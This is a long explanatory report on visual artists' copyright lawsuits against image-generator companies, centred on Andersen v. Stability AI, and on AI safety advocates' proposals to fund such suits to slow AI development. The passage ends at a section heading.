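# Artists' copyright lawsuits against image generators and the case for an alliance with AI safety advocates

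## How image generators use artists' work, and how artists responded in 2022

An image generator is an AI model that makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 all reached a wide public in 2022. All three had learned from enormous collections of captioned pictures. For Stable Diffusion, the best documented of the three, nobody had asked the people who made the pictures for permission. Since January 2023, visual artists and the photo agency Getty Images have sued several makers of image generators for copyright infringement. A few people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe proposed backing such suits, because they thought that requiring consent for training data would slow AI development. Whether it would depends partly on how the models use pictures.

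### How a diffusion model learns from pictures

The British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, in August 2022. To train the model, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, anything from a light grain to near-total static, and has the model estimate that noise. The software then compares the estimate with the noise it added and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to reduce the error. It repeats this process an enormous number of times. To tell noise from picture, the model has to learn what pictures tend to look like, including where edges fall, how fur differs from cloth, and how fog in a painting differs from fog in a photograph.

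The exercise takes place on a compressed version of each picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this step to save computing power. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' own description of the model, gives the proportions. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. The compressed version is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. This reduction is a large part of why the finished model could run on a home computer.

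The caption comes in through a second model, a text encoder, which turns words into numbers that the main model takes into account each time it estimates noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the model estimate the noise "in" it, removes a portion and repeats, typically some dozens of times. To strengthen the pull of the prompt, the software makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

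guided estimate = estimate without prompt + scale × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The model card's sample code sets the scale at 7.5. An artist's name in a prompt works like any other word, shifting every estimate toward the visual features associated with that name in training.

### LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links

The captioned pictures came from LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe in *LAION-5B* (2022) how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They pulled out every image that had alt text, the short description that website owners attach to a picture for blind readers and search engines. They then downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares pictures with words, to score how well each one matched its text. They dropped the poor matches,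 about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates, which left 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

Each entry in the dataset consists of a picture's web address, the text and measurements such as the picture's size and the estimated chance that it carries a watermark, but not the picture itself. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation discarded the images after analysing them, and that anyone who wants to train on them must download them again. LAION and the developer therefore each copied the images at least once. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that people use the dataset in its current form only for academic research.

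Stable Diffusion's developers trained it first on the English pairs, then on a subset of 170 million large pictures, then on subsets that a scoring program had rated as attractive. The first stage ran for 237,000 steps. At the model card's batch size of 2,048 pictures per step, that stage used about 485 million pictures, roughly a fifth of the English pairs. Finding a picture in LAION-5B therefore gives an artist good reason to suspect that the model trained on it, especially if the picture is attractive, but doesn't prove that it did.

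LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found about a thousand links to suspected child abuse images. LAION (2024) reissued a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, finding that LAION could rely on the EU's text and data mining exception. This exception permits copying for automated analysis, but lets rights holders opt out unless the copying is for scientific research. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists a further appeal as pending. The ruling covers a research body that compiled a list, so it may not extend to a company that sells pictures.

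### Artists find their names and their pictures

Users of Stable Diffusion shared their prompts, so artists could see how often strangers used their names. MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) reported on Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator who had worked on Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. On Lexica, a site that tracked more than 10 million generated images and their prompts, his name had come up about 93,000 times. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo had each come up around 2,000 times or fewer. Rutkowski at first thought this might bring him new viewers, but then he searched for his name online and found images with his name attached that he had not made. He had also been adding English alt text to his uploads to help blind readers, which made his work easier to scrape.

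To find out what was in the training data, the writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison loaded a sample into a searchable database. Willison gives its size as 12,096,835 entries in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*. Nearly half the pictures came from 100 web domains, and Pinterest supplied by far the most. Only 15 captions in the sample mentioned Rutkowski. The sample covered half a percent of the English list, so the true number must be higher, but the contrast with 93,000 prompts suggests that a name's popularity among users is a poor guide to how much of the artist's work a developer took. Baio had already written, in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022), that these systems probably would not exist if they had needed artists' permission. He was making a point about ethics and did not test the claim, but it is very close to the premise of the later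 safety proposal.

The Berlin artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst opened Have I Been Trained, a site for searching the whole dataset. Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco concept artist who designs how characters and places will look before a film or game goes into production, was among those who found their own work in it. For a later Senate hearing, Ortiz (2023) listed Black Panther, Doctor Strange and Loki among her credits. The painter Steve Henderson's manager told MIT Technology Review that Stability AI had not answered her request to remove his work. The company's technology chief advised unhappy artists to write to LAION, which now responds to such requests by saying that a list of links contains nothing to remove.

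### The ArtStation protest and the lobbying fund

ArtStation is a portfolio site where film and game studios look for artists. Users of image generators often added "trending on ArtStation" to their prompts to get a more polished result. In early December 2022, generated pictures began appearing on the site's homepage. Members responded by uploading a "No AI Art" image to their portfolios, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* put the number of participants in the hundreds after two days. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported that the image had been uploaded thousands of times within a week and dominated the trending page. The protesters were still a small minority of the more than three million users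 the site claimed.

ArtStation declined to ban generated pictures but added a "NoAI" tag for artists who wanted to keep their work out of AI systems. According to USA Art News, this failed to calm people because training stayed allowed by default and artists had to tag their works one at a time. In the terms of the later policy debate, this was an opt-out, under which training may go ahead unless the rights holder objects. Most of the protesters wanted an opt-in, under which a developer needs permission first. The tag also could not undo past training. Basic Income Today's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation* pointed out that Stable Diffusion had been trained on its ArtStation pictures long before, so the protest would have no immediate effect on the models people were using.

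The same month, the Concept Art Association, an advocacy group for artists in the entertainment industry with Ortiz on its board, began raising money to lobby in Washington. Its fundraiser, *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, had a goal of $270,000, including $187,500 to pay a full-time lobbyist for a year. It has raised $285,560 from about 5,200 donors, an average of about $55 each. The group wanted Congress to update copyright and privacy law, and it wanted generators to be trained only on public domain or licensed work.

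By the group's own account, its lobbyist and members met more than a dozen congressional offices in the first year, a lot for a newcomer, as well as the Copyright Office and the Federal Trade Commission. Ortiz also testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The group credits those meetings with a line about supporting creators in the AI framework of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Its list of achievements includes no new law, but shows that the artists first teamed up with the Copyright Alliance, the Authors Guild, songwriters' groups and other bodies whose business is intellectual property.

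### What copyright law protects

Copyright gives the maker of an original work the exclusive right to reproduce it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the stages at which an AI developer may copy works without permission. Developers download and convert works to build a dataset, then make further copies during training, some of them very short-lived. Outputs may also reproduce a protected picture. Whether the trained model is itself a copy is disputed. One group told the office that Stable Diffusion's parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, against some 80,000 gigabytes of pictures in the English part of LAION. That is less than two bytes per picture, too little for any compression method to store them all. Yet a model can memorise some of them. The office cites a case in which the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-duplicate of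 a portrait from the training data, and CompVis acknowledges some memorisation of pictures that appeared in the data more than once. In the office's view, the parameters infringe only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from a particular work.

Copyright does not protect style. It covers the particular expression in a work, while ideas, methods and manners of painting remain free for anyone to use. A generated dragon in Rutkowski's style infringes only if it closely resembles the expression in one of his own dragon paintings. Artists feared imitation at scale most, but the law gave them little protection against it. The copying that took place during training was the better legal target.

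Even copying that would otherwise infringe may be lawful in the United States as fair use. The defendant has to prove it, and the statute, in the text published by GovInfo, tells judges to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask here whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.
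2. The nature of the work. Paintings and illustrations get stronger protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the defendant took. Training takes whole pictures, which courts may still accept if the purpose requires it.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value, including lost sales and lost licence fees.

Judges weigh the factors together, and the first and the last usually matter most. AI developers often cite a 2015 appeals court ruling that let Google scan millions of entire books to build a search index. Rights holders prefer the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, under which a new use is less likely to be fair if it serves much the same purpose as the original.

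A US lawsuit can end well before a trial. The defendant usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. If the case survives, both sides must hand over relevant documents, a stage called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on claims whose key facts are undisputed. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which matters to illustrators who could never pay for a case alone. A judge must first approve the class, so Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* describes the artists' main suit, filed by three of them, as a proposed class action.

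### Safety advocates in 2022 and 2023

In this report, safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. In 2022 they were a small community of researchers, nonprofit staff, donors and online writers, in overlapping groups centered on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the discussion site LessWrong and the effective altruism movement. Quite a few worked at AI companies. They became much better known in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and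 nuclear war.

AI safety advocates worried mainly about general-purpose models and very little about image generators. General-purpose models kept becoming more capable as developers scaled them up with more computing power, data and parameters, but nobody had a reliable way to make them pursue the goals their developers intended. Some advocates wanted to slow development to allow time for research on this problem and for governments to write rules. Others thought a slowdown was unachievable or feared it would let less careful developers take the lead. Of the three ingredients of scaling, data had a particular appeal for those who wanted a slowdown, because much of it belonged to people outside the industry, some of whom were already angry.

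## The proposal that safety advocates back artists' lawsuits

### A question on LessWrong

In October 2022, about three months before the first artists sued, a LessWrong user asked whether people worried about AI should push to make developers license their training data. The user reasoned that every gain in AI capability leaves less time for safety research. Developers had trained language models on vast amounts of text without a licence, so a licensing requirement would reduce the supply of data and make the models less capable. Some artists already felt that OpenAI had violated their rights by training DALL-E 2 on their pictures, but suing in the United States is expensive. Safety advocates could help pay for a suit, and a well-funded case would be more likely to set a precedent.

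The user's model was Peter Thiel, the investor who secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against Gawker, a gossip site that had outed Thiel as gay. Gawker lost in 2016 and went bankrupt. The comparison holds for funding, since a rich outsider can keep a plaintiff in court for years. But Thiel needed only one large damages award against one company, while the LessWrong proposal depended on a legal rule that would bind every developer, including those no artist had sued.

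Most of the replies were sceptical. One commenter, who said they had no legal background, expected US courts to treat model training as transformative and therefore fair use. They advised anyone who liked the idea to work for new legislation instead. They also warned that licensing would favour giant companies, which could afford it, and countries with little respect for the law. Another called it evil to ban such models indirectly, and told supporters to campaign openly for a ban if they wanted one. One commenter worried that a shortage of data might lead developers toward a more dangerous kind of AI.

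In the most useful reply, a commenter noted that OpenAI appeared to have trained GPT-3 partly on pirated books, and that downloading a pirated book could break the law whatever the company did with it afterwards. American judges later took this distinction between downloading a book and using it seriously.

Two months later, the LessWrong user thehalliard (2022) independently proposed much the same idea in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?* This version relied more on the burden of compliance than on scarcity. A law might require web scrapers to exclude the data of people who had refused consent. Even if few people refused, excluding their data or removing it later could be costly, which "could at least buy time". The question drew only a couple of short replies, one of which pointed out that website owners could already use a robots.txt file to ask scrapers to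 stay away.

### Remmelt Ellen's plan

Remmelt Ellen turned the idea into a project. He had co-founded AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to start doing safety research, and had helped build the effective altruism movement since 2015. By 2023 he had become one of the movement's harsher critics, mainly because he thought its support for AI companies had helped them grow. In September 2023 he published his plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, during a week of debate there about whether to pause AI development. He had drafted it for a funder and left out the details of the project.

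He mainly argued that safety advocates did not have to wait a year or two for new laws, because AI companies were already breaking existing ones. He thought the companies violated copyright, personal data protections and the ban on child abuse images when they scraped the web for training data. Artists and writers had already begun to lobby and, by his count, had filed six class actions in the United States. They were short of money, which safety donors had plenty of.

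Ellen wanted to bring a case in the European Union, where he thought the law was stronger. The EU's exception for text and data mining comes from a 2019 directive, which keeps an older rule that such exceptions may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. An image generator that competes with the illustrators whose work it was trained on arguably does both. Ellen concluded that commercial scraping of this kind was illegal.

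Ellen presented this as settled when it was only a respectable argument. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* describes the reach of the text and data mining exception as the "central battleground" in nearly all the EU's AI copyright cases. Ellen also wrote that nobody had yet sued in the EU, but the photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION on 27 April 2023, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany landmark court decision deals with AI training and copyright*. A few weeks before making that claim, Ellen had made a narrower one that holds up better, that nobody had sued a major AI company there on behalf of creative workers.

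He took his strategy from the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. Ellen credited these suits with holding back coal during the first Trump administration, while Congress argued about the climate. He hoped the copyright case would become a template for later suits, which could use employment law on behalf of underpaid data workers, product safety law against harmful uses, and environmental law against polluting data centres.

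The Sierra Club had two advantages that safety advocates lack. First, US clean air law allows private citizens to sue polluters, so the group could choose its own targets. Only someone who holds rights in a work can sue for copyright infringement, so safety advocates would need artists, writers or publishers to bring these cases. Second, closing a coal plant stops it from burning coal, but an AI company that loses a copyright case keeps its computers and researchers and may be able to train again on other data.

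Ellen preferred courts to regulators partly because he distrusted the regulation that other safety advocates wanted. He argued that rules based on risk assessment are written on the assumption that companies will keep building the technology, and that they give those companies a large part in deciding what counts as a risk, whereas in court a company can only try not to lose. As an example of this influence, he cited OpenAI's lobbying against a "high risk" label for its GPT models in EU law.

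Ellen also thought that an unconditional grant to artists would ease the conflict between AI safety advocates and AI ethics researchers, though he did not expect the two camps ever to like each other. Ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, and many of them resented the money and attention that went to the risk of extinction. They had supported the artists but had little funding to offer. One commenter who liked the plan doubted that it would ease the conflict, having grown pessimistic about one-sided gestures from the safety camp.

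### What became of the plan

Ellen had been raising money since the middle of 2023 on Manifund, a website where people post funding requests and donors discuss them in public. Remmelt Ellen's *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling* asks for $40,000 to pay him for six months while he coordinated the work. If more came in, it would go to one or more of these:

- $40,000 for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer
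- $45,000 to prepare a class action by data workers against OpenAI
- $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case
- $48,000 for two legal experts to spend four weeks comparing legal routes in Europe

The five items total $218,000, less than the Concept Art Association set out to raise for its lobbying. The $218,000 would have paid for research and preparation, but hardly for a contested copyright case against a large company. Ellen thought the field could put millions of dollars to use.

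He had talked with leaders of the Concept Art Association, the Authors Guild, a voice actors' association and the European Guild for AI Regulation, and he counted more than 25 organisations acting for people whose data AI companies had taken. He had also helped organise a meeting in Brussels about possible lawsuits. At the meeting, the head of litigation at a longtermist organisation, one that gives great weight to the distant future, decided to "probably" hire the two legal experts if a donor would pay. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, was helping to look for lawyers who would give initial advice for free.

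The public response on Manifund was poor. One commenter could not see how suing companies would cause less conflict than working with them, objected to Ellen's insults to the safety community on Twitter, and would rather have paid him to lead a protest march. Another, Kerry Vaughan, offered $500 outside the platform to reward Ellen's courage in criticising people he depended on for money, not to endorse the lawsuits.

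Little had changed a year later. Ellen's *Fifteen Lawsuits against OpenAI* (2024), a list of American cases that ends with an appeal for donors, reported that the research group Legal Priorities had been "almost funded" the year before. This was very likely the organisation from the Brussels meeting. The European Guild was making progress but was "seriously underfunded", and Trupia's suit had stalled. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the list, Ellen told a reader that he was still waiting for a funder to listen to the workers' groups he knew. No public evidence suggests that the plan was ever funded or that anyone filed the European case he had described.

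Other plaintiffs did sue in Europe. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists a suit by the Danish music rights organisation Koda against the song generator Suno, and one by the Italian companies RTI and Medusa against the search company Perplexity. The European Commission's *German court rules in favour of music rights management organisation against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the German collecting society GEMA won a ruling in Munich in November 2025 against two OpenAI companies over song lyrics in ChatGPT. OpenAI's appeal is pending. These plaintiffs have legal departments and income from members' fees or revenue, and did not need a grant from AI safety advocates.

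The same happened on a larger scale in the United States. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), a running tally, listed 51 copyright suits against AI companies by 16 September 2025. The website's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) shows 138 as of 29 August 2026. Most concern text, music or video rather than pictures. Copyright owners therefore went to court without money from safety advocates, and anyone who thinks the missing alliance was a great loss has to show that the money would have produced better cases, or cases that nobody else would bring.

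### The four steps the proposal needs

None of the proposal's supporters wrote out the whole argument in order. Pieced together from their posts, it requires four things to happen:

1. **A legal win.** Artists or other rights holders defeat an AI company in court, on the ground that it trained on their work without permission.
2. **A consent rule.** The win obliges developers in general to get permission before they train, or at least to respect a refusal. The rule has to reach the general-purpose models that safety advocates fear, and not only image generators.
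3. **Less or dearer data.** Developers cannot easily replace what they lose, or must pay enough for it to affect their plans.
4. **Slower development of dangerous systems.** The shortage delays the most capable models, and does so without handing the lead to a less careful developer.

The following sections test these steps against court records, settlements and experiments.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Ellen cited a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events, that gave a 24 percent chance of US copyright law making generative AI trained on scraped art illegal in 2027. That estimate covers roughly the first two steps. If each of the other two had a 50 percent chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of all four succeeding would be 6 percent. A small grant would raise that chance by only a fraction, because other people were already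 paying for most of the lawsuits.

A 6 percent chance of delaying a catastrophe might still be worth $218,000. The benefit also doesn't depend entirely on the full chain, since a suit that never produces a rule can still make a company spend money and time.

One argument for the second step is that a consent rule might be easy to enforce. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guessed as much in a comment under their own LessWrong post, *Some Thoughts on AI Art*. Only a few organisations can afford to train large models, the comment argued, and they would mostly police themselves because none would want to spend that much and then have a court order it to discard the model. The commenter was much more pessimistic about the last step, and thought that in the longer run a ban on training with copyrighted work would not matter very much, because the technology would improve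 in other ways.

### The coal plant and the neighbours

Several readers of Ellen's plan objected that artists were not suing to prevent extinction. Another commenter replied with an analogy in which an environmental group wants to stop a new coal plant because of its carbon emissions. The neighbours want to stop it because it will spoil their view, and they have noticed that the developer never got proper planning permission. They are already protesting and suing. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy only the neighbours. The commenter thought the environmentalists would still be "insane" to withhold support, because the suits cost the developer money and delay the project, new sites are hard to find, and people who would never have joined a climate campaign are doing most of the work.

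This does answer the objection about motives. Allies don't need to share the same reasons, and neighbours who delay a plant delay it just as long whatever their reasons. The growth in lawsuits shows that the commenter was also right about who would do the work.

The analogy with power plants assumes that training data, like a site for a plant, is hard to replace. A power plant needs land, water, a grid connection and a permit, all in one place. An AI company that loses the right to train on one collection of pictures can look for another, buy a licence, or use works whose copyright has expired. Whether these substitutes are good enough is a factual question about data that the analogy doesn't answer.

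The lawsuits also differ in timing. The neighbours sue before construction begins, when a judge can stop the project by enforcing the permit rules. Artists found their work in Stable Diffusion after Stability AI had released the model and thousands of people had downloaded it. A judge could award the artists damages or forbid the company to distribute the model further, but could not recall those copies.

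The artists were mostly angry at image generators, which worried safety advocates very little. When three artists sued in January 2023, they chose Stability AI and two other companies in the image business, and left out OpenAI, the target proposed on LessWrong. Safety advocates had to hope that a ruling against the image companies would also apply to OpenAI.

### Payment, precedent and delay

Some critics opposed any such alliance, as the researcher Matthew Barnett did in an essay, or worried that it would harm good relations with AI companies. Others shared Ellen's aim but doubted his method.

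One of them, who wanted an indefinite global pause, argued that money could satisfy the artists. Companies might pay royalties, or a government might tax AI profits and give everyone a basic income. The artists would then have little left to object to, and the companies would go on building systems that might kill everyone. Ellen replied that a basic income was politically unrealistic, and that artists "don't just want to be paid money" but want companies to ask first. He said the artists he had talked to also wanted there to be no large generative models that regurgitated their works, a goal he called "locally aligned" with what safety advocates wanted.

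He was probably right about the artists he knew, but artists who have a right to be asked can also set a price. The Concept Art Association campaigned for models trained only on public domain or licensed work, and an artist who sells a licence has given consent. How much a consent rule slows developers therefore depends on how many rights holders refuse to sell and how much the others charge. An outside funder has little control over this. In the United States, the client decides whether to settle, even when someone else pays the lawyers, and a class settlement binds every member who does not opt out. Safety advocates could therefore fund years of litigation and see the artists settle for money.

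Another commenter warned that if artists lost, the precedent could help AI companies in later cases, so a failed suit might do more harm than no suit. The commenter cited Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, whose court defeats against technology companies had, in the commenter's view, weakened the agency. Ellen agreed that this was a strong point, and he had listed the same risk in his funding request. To reduce the risk, he wanted to prepare the European case slowly. He thought the Americans had filed in haste and made technical mistakes, such as describing a generator's pictures as mosaics of its training images. He added that courts in continental Europe do not set binding precedents, although judges look at earlier decisions.

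That last reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because a defeat at the Court of Justice of the European Union would do more damage than a defeat before a single American trial judge. When the court interprets a directive, such as the one behind the text and data mining exception, national courts in every member state have to follow its interpretation. The $40,000 for a man suing OpenAI without a lawyer is also hard to reconcile with careful preparation.

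The risk of a bad precedent does not really count against helping artists. Rights holders were going to sue anyway, well or badly, and any of their suits could set one. That risk gave safety donors as much reason to pay for better lawyers and expert witnesses in cases already under way as to stay out of bad cases.

The advocate of a global pause also thought the courts were too slow. Climate campaigners had spent decades on litigation, and AI campaigners would have perhaps a tenth of that time. The commenter offered to contribute if any case could finish within six to twelve months, but expected OpenAI to prolong its appeals until the outcome no longer mattered. Ellen answered that a treaty would take even longer. Governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though everyone had seen pictures of the bombs. A lawsuit involves only a few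 parties and follows an existing procedure, and many suits can run at once.

Ellen had a fair point about treaties, but lawsuits are still slow. Kneschke's case against LAION took more than two and a half years to get through its first appeal, and he has since gone to Germany's Federal Supreme Court, according to Taylor Wessing. No suit of this kind could have met the commenter's deadline. For anyone who expected dangerous AI within a few years, the plan made sense only if lawsuits could change companies' behavior before a final judgment, through legal costs, settlements or fear of losing.

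### Others who wanted consent rules

Some safety advocates wanted the same restriction on data but thought legislators should impose it. The best known is PauseAI, a campaign group that seeks an international halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. In the October 2024 version of its policy proposal, PauseAI (2024) lists a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material among the additional measures that would slow AI down. The group says in two sentences that a ban would help with copyright problems and slow both the growth of inequality and progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

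Taken literally, PauseAI's proposed restriction is stricter than anything the artists' lobbyists asked for, because it makes no exception for licensed work. Nobody could avoid it by paying for a licence, which would meet the objection about payment. It would also stop illustrators from selling training licences, so artists might not welcome it.

The idea came up again on LessWrong when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. One poster, who had read most of the complaint, did not think courts should treat training as infringement under existing law, but wanted lawmakers to change the law so that it would be. A commenter called this "great news" and argued that requiring consent would pass some of the profits of automation to the people whose work had made the models possible. It would also slow AI development, the commenter argued, leaving more time for research and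 regulation. The commenter wondered whether safety advocates had picked up their opposition to such rules from AI companies, since even OpenAI employees who worried about extinction had argued against the rules.

At about the same time, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read survey of AI news, endorsed the factual part of the argument. In *Copyright Confrontation #1* (2024), he predicted that requiring explicit permission would severely shrink the available data, greatly raise costs and make the resulting models worse. He did not treat this as a reason to support the newspaper, and he thought most creators would get nothing without such a requirement. The post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning of extinction, who thought copyright law was so insane that he didn't care which side had the better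 legal case.

Readers at first downvoted the comment that welcomed the lawsuit, which surprised its writer. One participant in the discussion granted that all AI progress might be progress toward doom, but still thought this a poor reason to outlaw training on copyrighted text, and compared it to banning electric cars because one dislikes Elon Musk's politics. The supporter of consent rules preferred to judge such a law by its consequences, which they expected to be good.

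## Andersen v. Stability AI

Ellen published his plan eight months after artists first sued the makers of image generators. A month later, a judge dismissed most of the suit. The artists amended their complaint, and much of it survived a second round of motions to dismiss. But almost four years after they sued, no judge has ruled on whether the companies needed the artists' permission.

### The complaint of January 2023

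Three artists filed the suit in federal court in San Francisco on 13 January 2023. Sarah Andersen draws the web comic Sarah's Scribbles, Kelly McKernan paints in watercolour and gouache, and Karla Ortiz is the concept artist who had found her work in LAION-5B. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) named Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt as defendants. DeviantArt, an online art community, had just released DreamUp, its own generator built on Stable Diffusion. Its members had particular reason to feel betrayed, because the artists estimated that some 3.3 million pictures from the site were in the subset of attractive images that Stable Diffusion's developers used to refine the model.

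To show that their work was in the data, the artists searched Have I Been Trained and the database that Baio and Willison had built. Andersen counted more than 200 of her works, McKernan more than 30 and Ortiz at least 12. They sued for copyright infringement and on several other grounds, on behalf of everyone whose work the companies had used. Bloomberg Law's *AI Art Generators Hit With Copyright Suit Over Artists' Images* quotes a Stability AI spokesperson as saying that anyone who doubted this was fair use "does not understand the technology and misunderstands the law".

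The artists challenged the copying that took place during training, but they also made a broader claim. They argued that every picture Stable Diffusion produces infringes copyright, which would have made the product nearly impossible to sell. For this to be true, the outputs had to be made out of the training pictures, so the artists' lawyers called the program "a 21st-century collage tool".

### Why the collage description was wrong

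According to the lawyers, the software adds noise to a training picture in steps and records each step so that it can reverse them and recover the picture. They say the finished model therefore holds a compressed copy of everything it trained on, much like a folder of JPEG files, and answers a prompt by blending the copies whose captions match. Since nothing else goes into the blend, they argue, every output is a derivative work, meaning one based on an existing work, like a translation or a film adaptation. Only the copyright owner may authorise a derivative work.

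But Stable Diffusion doesn't store steps for particular pictures, and it has no stored pictures to blend when someone types a prompt. It uses the compressed pictures only as training exercises, and the corrections from all those exercises go into the same parameters, which have room for less than two bytes per picture.

The lawyers took their best illustration of blending from a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Berkeley, in which a program merged two photographs of faces into one convincing face. But Ho's team had supplied both photographs, whereas a person who types a prompt into Stable Diffusion doesn't supply any.

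The lawyers also tried the prompt "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream". All the dogs in the resulting images seemed to be wearing caps, but only one seemed to be eating ice cream. The lawyers concluded that the system could only copy from pictures tagged with those words and had found none that combined all three things. The failure is better evidence against the claim that the system makes collages, because a collage could easily combine separate pictures of a dog, a cap and an ice cream.

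Others quickly noticed the problem. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) wrote that the description "may not capture how such generators actually work", and Center for Art Law (2024) quotes from Stable Diffusion Frivolous, a website that technology enthusiasts set up to rebut the complaint. But the lawyers could quote Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, as saying that the model compressed the knowledge of over 100 terabytes of images. The description is also close to true for the small number of pictures that a model memorises.

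The artists also undermined their own argument by conceding in the complaint that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. The companies quoted this concession repeatedly.

### The first ruling

On 30 October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed nearly all of the complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, calling it "defective in numerous respects". He allowed the artists to amend most of the dismissed claims.

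McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims against the three companies for good because neither had registered their pictures with the Copyright Office. American law generally requires this before the owner of an American work can sue. Andersen had registered 16 collections, and Orrick limited her claim to those. Two of the three artists who brought the best-known case therefore could not sue on its main claim. Ellen's critics did not raise this practical problem with a plan to use artists as plaintiffs.

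The other claims failed mostly because the artists had not alleged enough facts. DeviantArt had neither scraped pictures nor trained a model, and the artists had said too little about what Midjourney trained on. Orrick told them to define "compressed copies" and to explain how a partly open-source program could contain them. He found it implausible that every output drew on copyrighted pictures. He also doubted that any claim about outputs could succeed unless the artists showed that the outputs substantially resembled their originals.

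The only claim to survive was that Stability AI had copied Andersen's registered works to train Stable Diffusion. The companies wanted her to list each work, but Orrick accepted her search results because LAION had gathered five billion images. This claim mattered most to anyone hoping for a consent rule, and it did not depend on the collage theory.

### More artists and a fourth company

The artists filed an amended complaint on 29 November 2023. Seven more had joined, including Greg Rutkowski, the fantasy painter Gerald Brom and the photographer Jingna Zhang. They also sued Runway AI, which they said had helped train Stable Diffusion and had released version 1.5.

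Six of the ten artists now had registered works in LAION-5B. Rutkowski, whose name had appeared in 93,000 prompts, did not, so he had to rely mainly on claims about the use of his name.

This time the artists cited research in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced training images, and added examples of what the generators produced when prompted with their names. They had also found a more useful remark by Mostaque, who said Stability AI had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. His description of the model was as wrong as the collage description, but he was the defendant's own chief executive.

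On 12 August 2024, Orrick's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let the copyright claims against all four companies go ahead. The order shows only that the artists' theories could win if the evidence supports them. Orrick did not decide whether training is fair use.

### Copying during training

The simplest theory has five steps:

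1. An artist owns a registered copyright in a picture.
2. LAION's dataset contains a link to it.
3. The developer downloads the picture from that link, and so makes a copy.
4. The artist has not given permission.
5. Fair use does not excuse the copying.

The companies' files should settle most of the first four. According to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), Runway has handed over more than 60 terabytes of LAION data. The artists say Stability AI supplied about 100 terabytes in more than 260,000 files, without an index. Stability AI replied that it normally keeps the data this way.

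In a 2025 dispute over evidence in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a magistrate judge called it "an open question" whether training on registered works breaks the law. She also refused to make Midjourney give the artists data from sources other than LAION, because their complaint covered only LAION pictures. The artists responded with a third amended complaint covering more datasets, according to MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026).

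Stability AI and Runway did not ask Judge Orrick to dismiss this theory in 2024. It is the artists' only theory about training itself, so it is the most likely to affect a developer of language models.

### The model as a copy, and its distribution

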